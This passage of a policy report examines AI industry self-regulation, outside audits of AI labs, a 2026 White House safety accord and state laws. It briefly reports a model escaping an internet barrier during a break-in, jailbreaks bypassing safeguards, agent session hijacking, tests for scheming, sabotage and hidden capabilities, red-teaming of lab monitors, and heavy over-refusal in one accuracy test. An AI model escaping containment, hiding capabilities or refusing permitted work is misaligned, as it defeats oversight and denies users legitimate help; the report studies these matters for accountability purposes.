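AI has newcomers too, and a voluntary body can't make them join. SpaceXAI, for example, isn't a member of the Forum.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, polices American stockbrokers and is the model for a proposed AI standards authority. A 1938 law lets an association of brokers write and enforce rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms that trade shares for the public generally have to join, so expulsion puts them out of that business. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

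The firms that FINRA regulates fund it, mainly through fees based on their size and trading. Its budget is more than $1 billion a year. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to impose more, so it publishes an account of how it spends them. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board.

FINRA can inspect a firm, fine it, suspend it or expel it, and can bar individual brokers from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers over misleading information and system failures. This was FINRA's largest penalty up to then. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

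Critics say that FINRA is too close to the firms that fund it and misses major frauds. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his Ponzi scheme. FINRA said in its defence that Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business that it had no power to inspect. The SEC had that power and also missed the fraud. The defence is less convincing for Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold fraudulent investments worth about $7 billion. A 2009 review commissioned by FINRA's board found that staff had received credible warnings about him and failed to follow them up properly.

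Economists have also questioned how well brokers' records protect customers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of offenders lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found work at other firms in the industry.

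These figures don't show whether brokers would behave better under a government regulator, because there is no comparable group of brokers without FINRA. FINRA does have one advantage over INPO in that it publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so the economists could study them and customers can look them up. FINRA's defenders add that the industry pays for thousands of specialist staff whom Congress might never fund.

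An AI equivalent of FINRA would find it harder to expel members. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, customers can move to one of thousands of others, and FINRA's budget hardly changes. An AI body with six members would lose perhaps a sixth of its income by expelling one, and might cut off a model that hospitals and government departments use every day. Fines or limits on a single model would be more credible threats.

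### When self-regulation works, and how different AI is

Self-regulation seems to work best when someone outside the industry can punish a company that ignores it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and the SEC oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no equivalent. King and Lenox tentatively concluded that an industry needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't profit from it.

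Other industries offer some support for this. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked on offshore oil and gas rigs was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The National Commission attributed the difference to safety cultures and regulation. It also described a voluntary SEC programme, begun in 2004, that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

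A self-regulatory body also needs some distance from its industry's lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute writes safety standards for drilling but is also the oil industry's main lobbyist, and it resisted stricter federal rules for years. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already meet. The Frontier Model Forum could have the same problem, because most of its directors do policy work for their own companies.

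Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gives fragmentation as one reason why INPO's methods don't suit drilling, along with varied technology, trade secrets and antitrust law. Fragmentation is less of a problem in frontier AI, where the handful of companies could easily gather their chief executives in one room to go through each lab's failures. But nuclear utilities faced little competition when they founded INPO, so they lost few customers by helping each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an agreement between them could lead to another antitrust lawsuit.

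Frontier AI also has few auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and a firm that displeased one factory had plenty of other possible clients. If only three organisations could test a frontier model properly, each would depend heavily on a few labs, even if a central fund paid the bills. Duflo and colleagues noted that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, but that recent American experience suggested concern for reputation wasn't enough without regulation.

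The biggest difference between AI and these other industries is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. Two competent teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings. If a lab's testers find that a model can't help with a biological weapon and outsiders find that it can, the lab may have cheated, or the outsiders may have asked better questions. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could then penalize an honest auditor. The bonus would be easier to apply to factual claims, such as whether the lab tested the version it released.

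AI also changes too fast for INPO's schedule of inspections every two years. That schedule suits a reactor that runs for decades, but Anthropic's Fable 5 came only two months after Mythos Preview. Inspectors could look at how a lab makes decisions instead of at each model, although Responsible Care shows that a good procedure can achieve little if nobody checks the results.

INPO solved its shortage of experts by matching industry salaries and borrowing staff from plants other than the one being inspected. In AI, borrowing staff would mean, for example, that OpenAI's engineers spend weeks inside Anthropic, where they would learn a competitor's methods as well as its mistakes. The technology investors' engineers already have some of this access under the partnership agreements, but they would be inspecting a company that their employer partly owns.

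## Outside checks already tried at AI labs

AI labs have mostly invited in non-profit researchers and government testers rather than borrowing engineers from competitors. Most of these outsiders have tested models, and a few have recently begun to check the companies' public statements about their own safety work.

### What an outsider can check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) starts with confirmation, in which outsiders check work the lab has already done. Suppose a lab decides that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the model did badly on a set of questions about viruses. An assessor could run the same questions again, which might reveal a scoring mistake. The assessor could also ask whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of textbook biology. Or the assessor could check the lab's whole argument,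 from the scores to the decision to release, for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

These methods miss different things. Someone who only reviews a test's design won't notice if staff ran it wrongly. Reading documents alone shows how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may not be how it works under attack.

Assessors can also test the model with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. A result is more convincing when two teams reach it by different methods than when one team gets it twice. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has its own tasks for measuring how well models do AI research, and Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their users. Other testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would.

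Finally, a lab may hire outsiders for skills it lacks, for example by asking virologists to write the questions. The Forum counts this as third-party assessment too, but these experts help the lab do its work rather than check its claims.

The Forum's report leaves out legal compliance and audits, which examine the company's conduct as well as its models. No test of GPT-4 could have revealed, for example, that Microsoft had skipped the joint review for its trial in India.

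METR has carried out the most detailed checks so far, but it was slow to call itself an auditor. Before most of the work described here, it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 came closer to an audit. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a lab's models help build their successors, the new models could gain dangerous capabilities before anyone has finished the safeguards.

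Anthropic invited METR to conduct an outside check, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, details of training runs and the computing power they used, and forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models itself.

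METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with clear instructions and clear right answers. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

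The estimate is quite sensitive to method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

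METR's access to unreleased models mattered because those models' scores make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that it did, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. That reason is plausible, especially from a company that was asking the whole industry to slow down. But the best evidence of faster research will often reveal how the lab got faster, so the same reason could justify removing almost anything important.

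METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they don't know for most company safety reports.

### What the August report left out

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version, and here its access was essential.

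Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for AI accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

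In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

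The public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression. Most people would take "not yet" to mean that the company was safely below the threshold, when Anthropic couldn't tell whether it had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

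In its IPO filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have sped up this change, although Anthropic was clearly already moving toward it.

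### METR's earlier reviews

METR first did a review of this kind in October 2025, when it assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to carry out sabotage that led to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Both organisations revised their documents during the review. METR warned at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

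In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) was much harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected that the survey had too few people and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

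METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report. The miscounted answer was a small error, but nobody outside the company could have found it without seeing the survey. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR did not consider whether the company was right to withhold it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of the risk that these agents could start operating outside the company's control. METR argued in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. A lab's own staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then.

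METR has also tried to break the systems that labs use to watch their AI agents for misbehaviour. METR lists a three-week exercise that one of its staff did at Anthropic in March 2026, and another at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI kept more control over METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, as its legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on it before publication. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a checklist of assurances that METR asked OpenAI to answer. METR asked because only the developer knows some facts that affect a test result, such as whether it trained the model in a way that would hide what it can do.

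### Evaluators with desks

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, partly to meet a pledge it had signed at the White House. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several other organisations. Anthropic's rule is that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it for money or operations. Accenture may well meet that rule, because it is huge and has many other clients. But a critical report could hurt Accenture's business with Anthropic. The two have been partners since at least December 2025, when they announced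 plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

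Anthropic and OpenAI each found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most simulations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

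A competitor has the skill to do this work and a reason to look hard for flaws, but it also has a reason to go easy, because the other company will publish findings about it in turn. The exchange covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have delayed the other's launch. OpenAI wrote that its newer model, GPT-5, did better on several of the weaknesses, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so it is hard to credit the exchange with the improvement.

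Neither company could count on keeping its access to the other's models. Wired reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

### Government testers

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute after deciding they needed experts of their own. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund both, so neither has to please a lab to keep its funding. But for most of their history, they could test a new model only if the lab agreed.

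The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. Of 40 hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they tested. The institutes had access before release, but published their findings on Claude about four weeks after Anthropic released it.

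Later tests led to product changes. In 2025 the American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed them within one business day. It also wrote that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. This is probably the clearest evidence that outside checks improve safety, although the fixes were quick and cost OpenAI very little.

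Federal testers could delay Fable 5's return in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had already restricted the model. But the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, which shows that a government tester can be financially independent of a lab and still work for an administration that is in a dispute with it.

| Check | Who chose the assessor | Who paid | What the assessor saw | Who controlled publication | What changed |
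|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on research speed, 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free AI use | Internal data and staff, but not the unreleased models | METR, with redactions by Anthropic | Anthropic declared its threshold met; METR's part is unclear |
| METR on risk reports, 2025–26 | Anthropic | METR's donors | Unpublished reports and some of the evidence | METR; Anthropic had redaction rights in the latest review | Revised drafts in 2025; METR expected a correction in 2026 |
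| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange, 2025 | Each other | Apparently each company for its own tests | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Each company for its own findings | Nothing clearly due to the exchange |
| US and UK institutes, 2024–25 | The governments, with the labs' consent | Taxpayers | Models, some before release | The institutes in 2024; mostly the labs in 2025 | OpenAI fixed flaws in 2025 |

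### Has anyone checked an investor?

No published check appears to have examined how a technology investor behaved towards a lab, or whether the two kept a joint safety commitment.

METR has worked with Google and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but in their role as AI developers, not as investors in other labs. Nothing suggests that METR looked at Google's dealings with Anthropic, for instance. The FTC and the CMA examined the partnerships, but they were investigating competition. Former staff and journalists revealed Microsoft's test in India.

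Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Those commitments could include promises to or from Amazon, though Anthropic hasn't said so. If METR's staff were allowed to read Anthropic's correspondence with Amazon, they might learn whether Amazon had pressed for an earlier launch.

They still couldn't tell from Anthropic's offices whether Amazon applies "safety best practices" on Bedrock, because Amazon runs that service. The Indian test has the same problem, since an assessor would have needed records from both OpenAI and Microsoft.

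### Secrets, money and access

Labs have good reason to worry about sharing secrets with outsiders. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

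Having assessors work in the lab's offices and on its equipment should reduce the risk of leaks, since fewer documents need to leave. Labs already accept a similar risk from their investors, several of which sell competing models. METR doesn't sell models, though its security is probably weaker than Amazon's.

Cost is a weaker objection. METR's staff spent about half a person-year on their eleven weeks at Anthropic, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a lab's full set of tests can take a lot of time and computing power, but assessors can concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. Donors also seem willing to pay. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than 20 times the Forum's 2025 revenue.

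Finding enough qualified people is harder. METR carried out most of the company-level reviews described here, so if it tends to miss a kind of problem, many of those reviews probably missed it too. It also works with the British institute and advises the European Union's AI Office. Anthropic's new evaluators may help. METR staff have argued that labs' reluctance to share information limits assessments more than METR's size does.

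Gyges considers METR too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges wrote this in September, before METR reported that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. That report is some evidence of independence, but its main finding helped the case Amodei was already making, that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down. The May review is better evidence, because Anthropic gained nothing from hearing that it had miscounted a survey.

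Gyges also complains that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR can embarrass a lab by announcing that it has lost access or that the lab has redacted something important. This may be enough for a lab that wants a reputation for openness. Mowshowitz favours a stronger remedy, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence.

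Even an assessor with complete access needs specific claims to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with choosing a friendly one. Many public promises between labs and investors, such as Amazon's about Bedrock, are just as vague.

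## Audit pledges and laws

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two of their investors, Google and Nvidia, each agreed to hire an outside safety auditor by a fixed date, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Outsiders can at least partly check whether the four companies keep this promise.

### The White House accord

President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026, and six companies signed a one-page safety agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. In August, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had got past a barrier meant to keep it off the internet.

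The document's title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Some coverage, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes what each company is supposed to have:

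1. Internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they meet safety requirements, and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team to manage those controls.
3. An external auditor to verify that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure that the company deals with the risks.

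According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump signed the accord alongside Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI while Sam Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought of the accord while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft. Huang helped to win over the other guests. According to two of Politico's sources, he and administration officials also helped to shape the text, which gave Nvidia a hand in writing the safety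 promises of labs it invests in. Two weeks earlier, Huang had called AI leaders irresponsible for frightening people.

The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that lied about keeping it might still face legal action, because American law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has applied that ban to companies' promises about their own conduct. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled. But a company that missed a deadline and admitted it would probably face only bad publicity.

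None of the four steps limits how fast the companies build or release models, although Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown 17 days earlier. Under the incentive model, competing labs would put an agreement on release dates in writing only if a government was involved. The companies left release dates out even though a government was involved.

### The two investors that didn't sign

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, were at the lunch. Neither company appears to have publicly explained why it didn't sign.

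The simplest explanation for why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign is that the accord is meant for companies that build frontier models, and they are better known for selling other companies' models. But both also train their own models, and Nvidia signed even though it makes nearly all its money from chips. It may have signed because Huang had helped to organise the accord.

Bezos may not have wanted to commit Amazon, since Andy Jassy runs it. But Brockman signed for OpenAI without being its chief executive, and the same reason wouldn't apply to Nadella, who is Microsoft's chief executive.

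The companies' lawyers may also have worried about antitrust law, since subscribers had sued four AI companies eleven days before the lunch over an alleged agreement to slow down. But all four defendants signed the accord, even though they had more reason than Microsoft or Amazon to worry about joint promises.

Microsoft and Amazon have supported some outside checks. Both signed the 2023 White House commitments and the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and Amazon has worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment. But they have no deadline under the accord for hiring an auditor, either for their own models or for the services through which they sell Claude and OpenAI's models.

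Google's signature may not cover its dealings with Anthropic either. The signatories wrote that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely. Google's auditor will presumably look at Gemini, and Anthropic's at Claude. If a safeguard works when customers use Claude directly from Anthropic but fails when they use it through Google's cloud, each auditor could reasonably treat the failure as the other's responsibility.

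The accord probably requires the biggest changes at Nvidia. The company isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, joined the Seoul commitments only after the summit, and scored lowest of the four investors in Wang and colleagues' review of the 2023 promises. But its main influence on the labs comes from supplying and financing their chips, and none of the accord's four steps deals with that.

### The December deadlines

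The accord originally had no dates. The six companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
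| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who had doubted the labs' sincerity about safety, is one of the task force's vice-chairs and attended the meeting. His presence makes the FTC less likely to object to the companies agreeing on dates, but it doesn't stop private customers from suing.

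The deadlines are in an odd order, since the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have any minimum standards to be audited against. The standards are also internal, so a company that wrote an undemanding one could pass its audit easily, much as a chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care by using less paper.

The board committees will probably meet too early to learn much from the auditors. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. An auditor who started similar work on 31 December would finish around 18 March, after the January meeting. The companies have not set a deadline for auditors to finish.

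The companies haven't promised to publish the results either. The roadmap is the only item on the list that they have to announce. A company could meet every deadline without telling the public whether its models were safe, or even whether its auditor had found a problem.

The scope of the audits is also unsettled. An auditor might examine only models on sale, or also models that a lab's staff use internally for months before release. It might check only that a control is documented, or try to break it. Anthropic already has METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and could perhaps meet the December deadline just by relabeling one of them as its auditor.

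Even with these gaps, the promise is better than Amazon's "shared commitment" to responsible AI development because people can check it. In January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditor is, and even a refusal to answer would be informative.

### Arguments over self-policing

Supporters present the accord as a first step that the whole industry could accept. Zuckerberg said so outside the White House and told reporters that it was meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a largely positive move towards self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

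Speed is a good argument for a voluntary deal. The companies went from a conversation at a dinner to a deadline for hiring auditors in just over three months, while the first American state law to require similar audits won't do so until 2028. A voluntary deal is also easier to correct than a law if the first audits measure the wrong things.

An auditor who reported directly to a board committee could also give directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors lacked when Microsoft ran its test in India.

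Critics doubt that companies racing each other will police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

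Trump's adviser David Sacks and Amodei both backed the accord but disagreed about what should follow. Basu reports that Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

The companies also haven't settled who is qualified to do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms could do the audits.

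Accounting offers one answer, which Congress adopted after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress required a listed company's independent directors, rather than its managers, to choose and pay its financial auditor. It also created a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect auditors and punish bad ones. The accord has a version of the first rule, since independent directors read the auditor's reports, but it has no separate body to inspect or punish auditors.

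Accreditation alone wouldn't be enough. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could lose their licences, and the old audit system still failed. The six companies are each hiring their own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

Even honest auditors may struggle to keep up. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor using last year's tests might correctly report that a model passed them all but miss its most dangerous ability.

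Some people worried about AI risk think stronger audits could backfire. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a proposal that goes much further than the accord. The proposal would require a lab to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, before releasing it. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the lab would have to halt development until it had answered their objections.

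Westover's first objection is that releases aren't the only danger. Thieves could steal a lab's research methods and use them to build something harmful, even if the lab itself never built or released a dangerous model. Blocking releases may also come too late. Westover compares relying on this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

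The second objection is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Westover expects that labs would go on taking the same risks, but with auditors' approval.

This second objection is stronger against some audits than others. An auditor can establish whether a lab ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, before the release date, but can't prove that a new model will never escape control. A report limited to facts about the testing would be hard to mistake for a guarantee of safety. The accord's auditors have the vaguer task of verifying that controls "work", which makes a misleading approval more likely.

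### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

If every company writes its own minimum standards, auditors will find it hard to compare them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could write common standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator.

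The labs had first wanted the federal government to oversee them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Two members of Congress from opposite parties released a draft AI bill at around the same time. By the autumn, the three companies had decided to launch the authority without government oversight, and they hoped to do so by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

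The change probably happened partly because the administration wasn't offering the oversight they had wanted. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology.

FINRA gets much of its power from compulsory membership and the SEC's supervision, and a purely private authority would have neither. It could write rules and inspect the labs that volunteered, but a lab that disliked a finding could leave and keep selling its models. Without some outside penalty, the authority would resemble the early Responsible Care program more than FINRA.

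An AI authority without a government supervisor would also have weaker legal protection against antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members, without explanation, to cut their direct telephone lines to two outside brokers. The Court let the brokers sue because the SEC had no power to review that decision. The AI authority would be in a similar position if it tried to punish a lab by cutting off the lab's access to customers or chips.

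Google would have a particular conflict of interest, because a strict ruling against Claude might cost Google money as a shareholder in Anthropic but bring Gemini new customers. Nothing suggests that Google would abuse its position, but with only three founding companies there would be few disinterested people to outvote it.

There may soon be several sets of standards. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to write their own, and the Frontier Model Forum already publishes guidance. Deutscher also mentions a framework for AI safety audits from the start-up AIUC, which consulted AI companies and more than 250 executives from large businesses. Competition between standards could improve them, but it could also let each lab pick the one it finds easiest to pass.

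### American state laws

Unlike the accord, state laws on frontier AI carry penalties. The sponsors of three of these laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

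SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Bad publicity and the risk of shareholder lawsuits probably matter more to a large lab than the fine.

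According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Unlike the accord, the law doesn't let these developers choose to go without an auditor. A lab could still look for a lenient auditor if it can choose among several.

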